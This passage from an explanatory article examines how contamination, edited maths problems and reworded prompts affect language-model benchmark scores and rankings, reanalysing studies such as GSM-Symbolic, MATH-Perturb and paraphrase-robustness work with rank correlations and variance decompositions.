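*EEFSUVA* (2025) takes its problems from lesser-known olympiads to reduce overlap with the contests that other benchmarks use. Nearly all the problems are at least five years old, though, so they could still be in the models' training data. A model that ranks lower on them than on a recent famous contest may be weaker on unfamiliar styles of problem. Contamination of the famous contest is not an obvious cause, because the recent problems may be the ones the model has not seen.

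For programming contests, the creators of *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) gathered 584 problems up to April 2025. They collected them before any correct submissions, hints or official solutions were online, which gives better protection than obscurity. The benchmark also deals with unequal difficulty by using a version of Elo ratings, a system from chess that places players, or here models and problems, on one scale. In the standard formula, a model that solves a share p of problems rated D has a rating of

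D + 400 log₁₀[p/(1 − p)].

Suppose a model solves 70% of the problems on one topic, where the problems have a difficulty rating of 1,000, and 40% on another, where they are rated 1,800. The model's own ratings are then about 1,147 and 1,730, so it is stronger on the topic where it solves fewer problems. The creators report a real case in which a model passed more of the problems on one programming technique, which were easy, but was better at another technique once they allowed for difficulty.

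Ratings like these could replace GSM1k's matching. A tester could rate the same models separately on old public problems and on new ones, and compare the two rankings. The problems' difficulty ratings would have to come from human contestants, because ratings based on the models' results would make contaminated problems look easy and hide the inflation in the models' ratings.

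## Maths problems with changed numbers or a changed solution method

Writing new problems to match an old benchmark, as was done for GSM1k, is slow, and the match is never exact. A tester can instead edit the old problems one at a time, so that each can be compared with its original. The old solution method still works if only the names and numbers change, but a small change to the conditions can make it fail. For example, the method for counting the ways to seat people in a row gives the wrong answer for a round table.

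### New names and numbers in school problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) turned 100 GSM8k test questions into templates. In one question, Sophie's nephew has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the question asks how many balls were in the tube. The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14. The template replaces Sophie, the nephew and the numbers with variables, and requires that the numbers still add up. A program filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 sets of 100 questions. The researchers read ten samples from each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

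Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models released in 2024 or earlier. Each model's score varied from set to set. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. The chat version of Gemma 2 9B scored 87% on the original questions, and averaged 88.6% with new names, 83.1% with new numbers and 79.1% with both. In the paper's chart of score drops, GPT-4o lost 0.3 points and an early Mistral model lost 9.2. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the original questions had leaked into the models' training data. They also hypothesised that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

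The paper does not compare model rankings, but its results table gives the scores needed to do so. Five base models have the same scores on the variants as their chat versions, which looks like a copying error, so this calculation excludes those base models. Across the other 20 models, the rankings on the 100 original questions and on the variants agree closely, with a Spearman's rho of 0.99 and a Kendall's tau of 0.94. Only five pairs of models change order, and three of those pairs are among four OpenAI models that scored between 93% and 96% on the originals.

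### How much of the drop was sampling error

Scores on different sets of 100 questions are bound to vary somewhat. If the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had a 79.1% chance of solving every question, its scores on such sets would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The actual standard deviation was 3.0, which is lower because every set used the same 100 templates, some easy and some hard. The variation still shows that the model solved some versions of a template but not others, since a model that solved each template either always or never would get the same score on all 50 sets. But a gap of 12 points between the best and worst of 50 sets is about what we'd expect from a standard deviation of 3.

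The evidence for the drop has a similar weakness. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a t-test to compare each model's average score on the 50 sets with its original score, and found significant differences for most models. But the test treats the original score as exact, when it comes from a single set of 100 questions and is as uncertain as the score on any other set. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 95% on the originals and averaged 91.7% on the variants. That gap of 3.3 points is large compared with the uncertainty in the average, which is about 0.3 points, but it is only 1.6 times the standard deviation between sets, which is 2.0 points. About one set in twenty would score as high as the original by chance. For Gemma 2 9B, the gap was 2.6 standard deviations, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

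The blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations* used the study as a worked example to show why language model research needs confidence intervals and hypothesis tests. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-ran 20 of the open models. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty, so that 50 variants of one question don't count as 50 independent pieces of evidence. They estimated the uncertainty by resampling the templates 2,000 times. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change in accuracy, and for five of those eight, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats.

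Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep the ranges close. In the toy template, for example, the total runs from 100 to 500, while Sophie's was 62. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for the size of the numbers, half of the remaining cases were no longer significant, so some models may have struggled with the arithmetic and not with the reasoning. However, a non-significant result doesn't prove that a model's score held up, because 100 original questions are too few to reveal a drop of one or two points.

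### An added clause that changes nothing

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added to each question a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

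Scores fell much further than they had with new numbers. Phi-3-mini lost 65.7 points, GPT-4o lost 32.0 and o1-preview lost 17.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that newer models declined more than older ones, but many of the older models had few points to lose. Mistral 7B v0.3 fell by 24 points, from 40.6% to 16.7%, while Phi-3-mini fell from 83.7% to 18.0% and still scored slightly higher. The original scores still predicted the order of the models on these questions fairly well, with a tau of 0.88 across the same 20 models as before.

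*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a re-test with frontier models of 2026. The models handled the new numbers easily, and their remaining mistakes were on questions where the added clause was ambiguous. The kiwi question is clear enough, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi, but if five of the kiwis had been rotten, a sensible reader might leave them out. The post treats such mistakes as a fault of the question and not as evidence that the models can't reason.

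### One problem in three versions

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, made both kinds of edit to the same problems. One of their originals asks for the range of a function, which means all the values that y can take:

- **Original:** y = (x² + 3x + 2)/(x + 1)
- **Simple edit:** y = (x² + 3x + 2)/(x + 2)
- **Hard edit:** y = (x² + 3x + 2)/x

The top of the original factors into (x + 1)(x + 2), so the function reduces to y = x + 2. Since x cannot be −1, y cannot be 1, and every other value is possible. The simple edit yields to the same method. The function becomes y = x + 1 with x = −2 excluded, so y takes every value except −1. (The paper's overview figure excludes −1 and −2 instead, which are the forbidden values of x.)

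In the hard edit, no factor cancels. The function is y = x + 3 + 2/x, and solving it requires noticing that x + 2/x is never between −2√2 and 2√2, so the range has a gap from about 0.17 to 5.83. GPT-4o divided out the fraction correctly but then applied the method for a range with a single missing point. It noted that x cannot be 0 and answered that y can be anything except 0.

### How Huang and colleagues built the two sets

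The original problems come from MATH, a benchmark of American high-school competition problems with five levels of difficulty. The best models already scored above 90% on MATH as a whole, so Huang and colleagues used only the hardest level. Twelve PhD students with strong backgrounds in mathematics wrote two versions of each problem. The version for the MATH-P-Simple set had to be solvable with the original method, while the version for MATH-P-Hard had to require a different one. Both had to stay as close as possible to the original text but have a different answer, so that a model could not score by repeating the original answer.

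A second annotator checked every problem. The researchers also reviewed each case where o1-mini's answer differed from the official one. That review would miss a wrong official answer if o1-mini gave the same answer, which could slightly favour o1-mini. Each final set has 279 problems.

MATH-Perturb tested 18 models on the original problems and both edited sets, without worked examples. The models also had no tools, because a short program can solve many of the problems by brute force. All 18 scored lower on MATH-P-Hard than on the originals, by between 5 and 32 points. On MATH-P-Simple the average drop was about 2.5 points, and three models improved.

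### Training problems and test problems

MATH comes in two parts, one for training models and one for testing them. Developers may freely train on the first part and should keep the second out of their data. Of the 279 originals, 164 came from the training part and 115 from the test part, and Huang and colleagues report the scores separately. The table gives seven of the models in per cent, along with an average over all 18 calculated from the published scores:

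| Model | Original, train | Original, test | Simple, train | Simple, test | Hard, train | Hard, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.9 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 97.4 | 79.3 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.7 | 92.2 | 87.8 | 95.7 | 77.4 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9 | 64.3 | 61.0 | 63.5 | 37.8 | 41.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8 | 67.0 | 57.3 | 60.0 | 38.4 | 39.1 |
| NuminaMath 7B | 51.2 | 33.0 | 44.5 | 33.9 | 18.9 | 14.8 |
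| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1 | 24.3 | 35.4 | 26.1 | 11.0 | 8.7 |
| MetaMath 13B | 32.3 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 7.8 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Average of 18 models | 55.9 | 51.2 | 51.7 | 51.1 | 34.9 | 33.0 |

On MATH-P-Simple, changing the numbers lowered the models' scores by an average of 4.2 points when the original was a training problem, but by only about 0.1 points when it was a test problem. Most of the drop therefore comes from problems whose originals the models had probably seen. On the test problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each lost more than 5 points and Phi-3.5-mini gained 7, but there were only 115 of these problems, so each change amounts to just six to eight answers.

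In the extreme case, MetaMath solved 32.3% of the original training problems but 7.3% of the same problems after simple edits. The lower score is close to its score on problems from the test set, so most of its success on the original training problems must have come from training on them.

The hard edits lowered the average score by 21.0 points for training problems and 18.2 for test problems. Prior exposure to the exact problems can explain little of this drop, because the models lost nearly as much on the test problems, whose originals they had probably never seen.

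### Which models changed places

Huang and colleagues report no rank correlations. Calculated from their overall scores for the 18 models, the agreement between the originals and each edited set is:

| Comparison | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and MATH-P-Simple | 0.99 | 0.92 | 6 of 152 |
| Original and MATH-P-Hard | 0.97 | 0.88 | 9 of 152 |

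(There are 153 pairs, but Llama 3.1 8B and Mathstral 7B tied on the originals.) The six pairs that swap on MATH-P-Simple also swap on MATH-P-Hard, where three more join them. The model that led on the originals comes first in each row:

| Pair | Original | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / o1-preview | 88.2 / 87.8 | 82.8 / 87.8 | 67.0 / 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B / GPT-4 Turbo | 58.8 / 57.0 | 51.6 / 55.2 | 27.2 / 34.4 |
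| NuminaMath 7B / Claude 3 Opus | 43.7 / 41.9 | 40.1 / 41.9 | 17.2 / 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B / Mathstral 7B | 37.3 / 36.6 | 33.3 / 36.2 | 13.6 / 14.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B / Phi-3.5-mini | 27.6 / 26.2 | 27.6 / 28.7 | 11.8 / 14.3 |
| MetaMath 13B / MAmmoTH2 8B | 21.1 / 12.9 | 7.5 / 17.9 | 5.7 / 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B / Phi-3.5-mini | 37.3 / 26.2 | 33.3 / 28.7 | 13.6 / 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B / Gemma 2 9B | 36.6 / 27.6 | 31.5 / 27.6 | 10.0 / 11.8 |
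| Llama 3.1 8B / Phi-3.5-mini | 36.6 / 26.2 | 31.5 / 28.7 | 10.0 / 14.3 |

The models in each of the first five pairs were at most five problems apart on the originals. The NuminaMath row matters most for a buyer. NuminaMath led Claude 3 Opus by five problems out of 279 on the originals but trailed it by 26 on the hard versions, too large a gap to be due to chance. Qwen2.5-Math fell behind GPT-4 Turbo in the same way. Both are small models specialised in maths that fell behind general-purpose ones, perhaps because their training had concentrated on problems like those in MATH.

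MetaMath clearly outscored MAmmoTH2 on the original problems, but MAmmoTH2 led by an even wider margin when the numbers were changed. MetaMath's original lead came entirely from the training problems. On originals from the test set, MAmmoTH2 led by 14.8% to 5.2%, so those scores alone would have correctly predicted which model did better on the simple edits.

In each of the last three rows, the model that leads by 9 to 11 points on the originals solves fewer MATH-P-Hard problems than the other model, by 2, 5 and 12 problems respectively. All four models in those rows score between 10% and 15% on MATH-P-Hard, and the two smaller gaps could easily be chance. Tau between the original and hard rankings is only 0.39 among the seven models that scored below 40% on the originals, compared with 0.89 among the eleven that scored above 40%.

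### Remembered methods that no longer fit

The annotators deliberately made the MATH-P-Hard problems harder, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that a model misapplied an old method. Huang and colleagues tried to separate misapplied methods from ordinary difficulty by reading the models' mistakes. For each model, they selected the problems where it had solved the original or the simple version but failed the hard one. These made up between 20% and 47% of the set, depending on the model. This let them compare the wrong solution with a correct solution to the easier version to see whether the model had carried over an assumption or a technique. They attributed arithmetic errors, missed cases and gaps in knowledge to ordinary difficulty.

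In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting next to each other. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 groups of three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly reasoned that all three must be neighbours and answered 1/12. But the second presenter must also sit in the middle, which happens in a third of the cases where the three are neighbours, so the correct answer is 1/36. In 20 attempts, Claude got the problem right half the time, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

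A model can also answer the original question instead of the changed one. One original problem asks for all the integers that satisfy an equation, and its hard version asks for only the smallest. In 5 of 20 attempts at the hard version, o1-mini correctly found 10 and 13 but gave both as its answer instead of just 10. These were its only failures on the problem.

Huang and colleagues estimate from 20 errors per model that such carry-over caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. They expect it to become more prominent as models improve, because stronger models make fewer ordinary errors. o1-mini's higher share doesn't mean that it is more prone to carry-over. If the estimates hold for all the problems where a model solved an easier version and failed the hard one, carry-over lowered o1-mini's score by about 8 points and Claude's by about 10, but 20 errors per model are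 too few to show a real difference.

The models rarely recited the original answers or text. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of the wrong answers on MATH-P-Hard matched the original problem's answer, and the researchers found only one response that repeated the original text word for word.

Huang and colleagues also tried putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This raised nearly every model's score on MATH-P-Simple, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which rose from 58% to 83%. The effect on MATH-P-Hard was mixed. With the example, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved. The researchers take the new failures as a sign that the example misled the model. Some may be chance, since o1-mini and Claude did not always give the same answer to the same problem. An unrelated example from the same subject was less useful than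 the original in almost every comparison, so the original solution usually helped more than it hurt.

### When nearly every model scores close to 100%

A default score stops predicting the order of models when they all approach the maximum, which is known as a ceiling effect. The four OpenAI models in Mirzadeh and colleagues' study show it well. Besides the versions described above, the researchers made a harder one that adds two clauses which do affect the answer, such as a discount on large bills. Accuracies are in per cent:

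| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |

On the original problems, the four models are within three correct answers of each other. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini tie on these, but they are 16 points apart when the problems have two extra relevant clauses. The model that comes last on the originals, o1-mini, comes second on both harder versions.

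The skill model from the image studies helps to explain why. Suppose two models would solve 98% and 99% of an unlimited supply of original problems, which puts them at 2.05 and 2.33 on the probit scale. A harder version that moves both down by 2 leaves them with 52% and 63%, so the gap grows from one percentage point to eleven. The difference in skill is the same on both versions, but it is harder to detect on the original. With 279 original problems, the models would make about six and three errors, and the weaker one would match or beat the stronger by luck about one time in five. On the harder version, that would happen less than one time in a hundred. If both models score 100% on the original test, it provides no information about which is more skilled.

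Adding more problems would help only gradually. GSM8k's full test set has 1,319 questions, and the four OpenAI models scored between 94.2% and 95.2% on it.

### Edited olympiad problems and newer models

Olympiad problems leave newer reasoning models more room to differ. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduces IMO-AnswerBench, for which its creators modified existing olympiad problems to make the test more robust. They also ran the models on the unmodified originals. The modified scores below are the original scores minus the reported gaps:

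| Model | Original (%) | Modified (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75.0 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7 | 68.2 | 3.5 |
| o4-mini (high) | 71.4 | 67.9 | 3.5 |
| o3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.8 | 23.0 | 1.8 |

Only the level changed, and tau is 1. The drops are close in size to those on MATH-P-Simple and nowhere near those on MATH-P-Hard. They also differ from each other by 1.7 points at most. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were close enough for that to reverse their order, and they lost the same amount. (The accompanying text mentions a gap of 11.2% for o4-mini, but the largest gap for that model in the published table is 6.3 points.)

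Score drops can differ more among models from 2026. When *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the presentation of contest problems in 13 ways, GPT-5.4's score fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while the scores of open-weight models fell far more.

An edit can also leave a problem with no solution, so any method that produces an answer is wrong. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) includes such edits, made by experts, among its changes to olympiad problems. Accuracy fell from 100% to 10% for Qwen3.5 on one problem and for the much smaller Qwen3-8B on another. The organisers present these as examples of edits that can disrupt a model, so they don't show how often such drops occur. The equal drops also can't be used to rank the two models, because each faced a different problem.

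## The same questions reworded

Rewording a question should preserve its answer and the method for solving it, both of which the hard edits in MATH-Perturb changed. A model that understands the question should therefore score the same. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found that most of 34 models scored lower on paraphrased questions, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, found that one alteration changed the ranking of six models in 63% of cases. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, concluded that models become robust to rewording as they master a task, and suggested that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

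These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Lunardi and colleagues measured how closely two rankings agree, Romanou and colleagues counted how often rankings differ at all, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measured how often a model repeats its own answer.

### Paraphrases mixed question by question

Lunardi and colleagues used six multiple-choice benchmarks with nearly 53,000 questions in all. The benchmarks covered school science, general knowledge, reading comprehension and, in HellaSwag, choosing the right continuation of a passage. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each question. The four answer options and their order stayed the same.

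The researchers then built 1,000 reworded versions of each benchmark, choosing each question's wording at random from the original and its five paraphrases. If all six were equally likely, about a sixth of the questions kept their original wording, which would make each drop in score about a sixth smaller than with paraphrases alone.

Most models did worse on these mixed versions. With the original wording of MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, 28 of the 34 models scored above the middle half of their mixed scores, five scored within it, and one scored below it. If the original wording were like any other, we'd expect about 17 models within the middle half and eight or nine on each side. But the ranking of models by median mixed score stayed close to the original ranking, with a Kendall's tau above 0.9 on every benchmark.

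This agreement is partly due to the models' wide range of average accuracy, from 87% for Mistral Large down to 24% for six models, which is about what guessing would score. Four of those six have the same scores as each other on all six benchmarks, and the other two differ from them by one point on one benchmark. They probably chose the same option every time, perhaps option 1, which the prompt used as its example. Rewording the questions can't lower the score of a model that always chooses the same option, so such a model will stay at the bottom of the ranking.

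If the rankings included all 34 models, 168 of the 561 pairs contain one of these six and a better model. A tau of 0.9 means that about 27 pairs switched order. If none of the switched pairs were among the 168, tau for the other 28 models would be about 0.86, which is still high.

Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones gave less consistent answers to the different wordings of a question (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models they gave more consistent ones (0.79). Lunardi and colleagues could not say why the most consistent small models were also wrong most often. The six models may also explain this result, because a model that always answers "1" would be consistent but often wrong.

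The evidence for the drops is weaker than the evidence for the stable ranking, because nobody checked the paraphrases by hand. The researchers took it as a good sign that adding wordings of a question increased the number of different answers models gave. But that number can't fall when a wording is added, so bad paraphrases would pass this check too. The paraphrasing instructions also told GPT-4o mini to complete sentence fragments naturally, which is risky for HellaSwag because its questions are unfinished passages. GPT-4o mini was also tested on its own paraphrases and came fifth.

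### One alteration applied to every question

Romanou and colleagues also used six multiple-choice benchmarks, but they applied the same alteration to every question at once. They tried 15 alterations in four groups:

- changes to words, such as typos, split words and extra spaces
- padding, which put five quotation marks, spaces or newlines at each end of the prompt
- added text, such as a persona or an emotional appeal
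- paraphrases by OpenAI's GPT-4o

An automatic judge checked 2,400 questions with the four alterations most likely to destroy the meaning and found only five that had lost information needed to solve them. Typos were more frequent than in most users' writing, because each word had a 50% chance of getting one.

The 63% figure covers six open-weight models, which anyone can download. Without worked examples in the prompt, added newlines and quotation marks changed the ranking most, with an average Spearman's rho between the default and altered rankings of 0.63 for newlines and 0.67 for quotation marks. Rho was 0.82 for typos, 0.84 to 0.89 for the three kinds of paraphrase, 0.88 for split words and 0.91 for spaces around punctuation. With worked examples, it was 0.74 for both newlines and quotation marks, and 0.96 to 0.97 for punctuation spaces and split words.

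When six models are ranked twice, Spearman's rho is 0.94 if two neighbours swap places, 0.83 if one model moves past two others, and 0.66 if the top model falls to fourth. By this measure, changing newlines and quotation marks reshuffled some of the rankings substantially.

These are the models' accuracies in per cent, averaged over the six benchmarks, without worked examples:

| Model | Default | Quotation marks | Newlines | Typos | Changed sentence structure |
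|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5 | 76.9 | 79.6 | 74.0 | 81.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5 | 62.0 | 76.9 | 70.0 | 77.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7 | 68.5 | 76.1 | 66.4 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 59.8 | 66.7 | 58.9 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 57.6 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 21.9 | 40.2 | 34.2 | 45.3 |

Quotation marks lowered Qwen 3 8B's score by 16.5 points and the smaller Qwen 3 4B's by only 7.2, so the 8B model went from 2.8 points ahead to 6.5 behind. A new sentence structure barely affected most models, but it reversed the order of the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, which had been 1.7 points apart. The trailing model gained 2.4 points and the other lost 0.9. Typos lowered every model's score by 7 to 9 points but didn't change the order in the table.

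The order by average accuracy can also hide changes on single benchmarks. Newlines gave the lowest rho, yet the models in the newline column are in their default order. Their rankings on individual benchmarks must have changed in ways that cancelled out in the average. With typos and worked examples, Qwen 3 32B fell from first place to fourth on average accuracy, from 77.9% to 59.6%, even though the average rho across benchmarks was 0.95. A large drop on one or two benchmarks would produce this pattern. For a buyer with one kind of task, the ranking on the benchmark closest to that task is therefore more useful than the average ranking.

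The clearest reversal in ranking came on GSM8k, a school maths benchmark that isn't multiple-choice. With the default questions, Qwen 3 32B led Llama 3.3 70B by 65.1% to 53.8%. Padding lowered Qwen's score to 20.5% and Llama's to 49.2%, while added text lowered Qwen's to 53.7% and raised Llama's to 65.6%. But both default scores look too low. The older Llama 3 70B scored close to 90% on GSM1k, a matched set of problems, so the marking program may have rejected many correct answers, as it did for some models in the GSM1k study. If so, answer format may explain part of the reversal.

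On the HumanEval programming benchmark, both models scored under 2% when words in the questions were changed, because they copied the broken words into their programs, which then failed to run. Such a test is a poor measure of which model programs better.

### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5

Romanou and colleagues also tested two commercial models. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, a cheap setting that many testers use, so a higher setting might have done better. By default, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% and GPT-5 scored 74.0%. For each group of alterations, this table gives the loss in points from whichever alteration hurt the model most:

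| Group | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Padding | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added text | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Average | 2.6 | 5.1 |

Choosing the worst alteration in each group makes the losses look larger, because it also picks out scores that were low by chance. Claude stayed ahead of the other model under all 15 alterations, and its lead was smallest, at 2.7 points, when the researchers inserted runs of extra spaces.

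Ten of the 15 alterations lowered GPT-5's score by between 3.5 and 5.7 points, although the alterations have little in common. Spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.7 points, a persona by 4.0 and a new sentence structure by 5.7. One benchmark on which GPT-5 did badly in all these runs could be responsible. The confidence intervals, which the researchers calculated by resampling the benchmarks, fit that explanation. For paraphrases, GPT-5's interval runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points and Claude's from 0 to 1.5.

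In a separate test with changes to words, step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced Claude's average drop, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

### Dividing the variation between questions and wordings

A model's answers vary partly because some questions are harder than others and partly because it answers the same question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. Romanou and colleagues separate the two. Let Y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, D the question and P the version of the prompt. Then

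Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

The first term is the variance across questions in the share of versions the model gets right. The second is the variance across versions of the same question, averaged over all questions. The researchers call the second term, as a fraction of the total, the brittleness score.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in every version, 20 wrong in every version, and the other 20 right in half of their versions. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance within each of the 20 unstable questions is 0.25, which averages to 0.05 over all 100. The brittleness score is 0.05/0.21, or 24%.

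The scores were roughly 50% for most of the open-weight models and above 25% for the commercial ones. A model can have a score this high even if its overall accuracy is the same in every version. In the example, accuracy could be exactly 70% each time if the model answered ten of the unstable questions correctly in every version.

The researchers ran each version only once, so the score can't distinguish a model that reacts to the wording from one that answers a question at random and would give different answers if the same prompt were repeated. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat the second term as an upper limit on the effect of wording. They could have separated that effect from random variation by running each prompt several times. The score also depends on which alterations the tester includes, since harsher ones raise it. It can therefore be used to compare models tested on the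 same set, but it is not a fixed property of a model.

### How a ranking can change often and still agree

Six models form 15 pairs. If each pair independently had a 5% chance of switching order, at least one pair would switch in 1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54% of cases. A 6.4% chance per pair would give the 63% that Romanou and colleagues found. But a single swap between neighbours in the ranking only lowers Kendall's tau from 1 to 13/15, or 0.87. A small rate of switching can therefore change more than half of the rankings while tau stays high.

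Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models. With that many models, a tau of 0.95 would mean that about 14 pairs had switched order, and Romanou and colleagues would count that as a changed ranking.

This arithmetic explains only part of the difference. Rho averaged 0.82 over the 15 alterations without worked examples, about what we'd get if one model moved past two others in every ranking. Independent switches at 6.4% would disturb the order less than that. Padding accounts for some of the difference, since Lunardi and colleagues tested only paraphrases. Their mixing of wordings probably matters too. A model that copes badly with one style of wording will score lower on a benchmark written entirely in that style, but if the styles are mixed at random, it will lose only a little on every version.

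*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares 15 models under several prompts. The median model's overall score varied across prompts by 14% of the gap between the best and worst models, and the strong models stayed clearly separate from the weak ones. But some models moved by up to seven places in the overall ranking. Scores in the middle of the ranking were so close that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 was enough to move a model past several others.

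### Answers that change while the scores stay put

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on questions without answer options, taken from two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two sets of maths problems (GSM8k and MATH-500). GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, which the researchers checked more strictly than Lunardi and colleagues had checked theirs. They discarded any that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks that the meaning was unchanged. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and agreed on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark.

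Average accuracy over all the wordings of a question, including the original, was usually within 5 points of the original accuracy and never more than 7.3 away. Faghih and colleagues regard the original score as a sound guide to how models compare, apart from occasional local changes in order. They give no rank correlations, but their published scores allow the calculation:

| Benchmark | Questions | Range of original accuracy | tau | Pairs that switch |
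|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 1,129 | 0–38% | 0.95 | 2 of 78 |
| TruthfulQA | 511 | 17–76% | 0.97 | 1 of 78 |
| GSM8k | 989 | 63–95% | 0.84 | 6 of 77 |
| MATH-500 | 152 | 30–96% | 0.97 | 1 of 77 |

Two models tied on GSM8k and two on MATH-500, which leaves 77 pairs to compare on each. All six pairs that switched order on GSM8k were less than a point apart with the original wording. Eight models scored above 90% there, and tau among them was only 0.55. GPT-4.1-mini scored highest with the original wording, but GPT-4.1 had the highest average across the wordings, by 0.1 points.

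On GSM8k, the drops were also similar across models. Every model lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points, and the strongest lost about as much as the weakest. Faulty paraphrases might explain part of this. If 2% to 8% of the paraphrases differ slightly in meaning from the original questions, every model, even a perfect one, would lose a few points. That would exaggerate the drops without changing the models' ranking. Faghih and colleagues found that a stricter check with several judges did not change their conclusions, although it would not catch faults that all the judges overlook.

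Results on individual questions changed much more than the averages suggest. For up to 23% of questions, the most common result across the wordings differed from the result for the original wording. Qwen 3 1.7B reached 23% on TruthfulQA, yet its accuracy would have stayed at exactly 16.9% if only its most common result on each question were counted. A score can stay the same when a model loses some questions it used to get right and gains as many others.

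Some mismatches don't involve a correct answer, however. On the factual questions, the researchers counted declining to answer separately from a wrong answer. Qwen 3 1.7B got about 1% of SimpleQA right, yet 22% of its results there were mismatches. At least 20 of those 22 percentage points must come from switching between a wrong answer and no answer, which can't affect accuracy rankings.

For uses where one bad answer could do serious harm, Faghih and colleagues propose counting a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every wording. This strict score was well below the original score for nearly all models, and the gap was widest for mid-ability models. The strict score depends on how many wordings are used, since each extra one gives the model another chance to fail. *The Wording Effect* (2026) similarly reports a model's best and worst accuracy across wordings alongside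 its usual score.

### Whether robustness follows from performance

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. They asked each question in 24 ways, combining two paraphrases, either two or four worked examples, three levels of random noise, and two settings of temperature (how randomly the model chooses words). They counted a model as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers were the same.

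Consistency rises almost linearly with performance across the 54 pairs of model and dataset. Performance explains 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and each extra point of performance goes with 1.05 extra points of consistency. On IMDB, where models judge whether a film review is positive, all nine models scored 95% to 97% and gave consistent answers to 81% to 94% of the reviews. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, they averaged 45% and were far less consistent.

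The researchers compare these results with a chance baseline, in which a model with accuracy p answers each version independently and so gets all 24 right with probability p²⁴. That probability is 48% at 97% accuracy and below 1% at 80%. The models did far better, but the baseline is easy to beat because it treats every question as equally hard. A model that always gets the same 80% of questions right would score far above it without being unusually robust.

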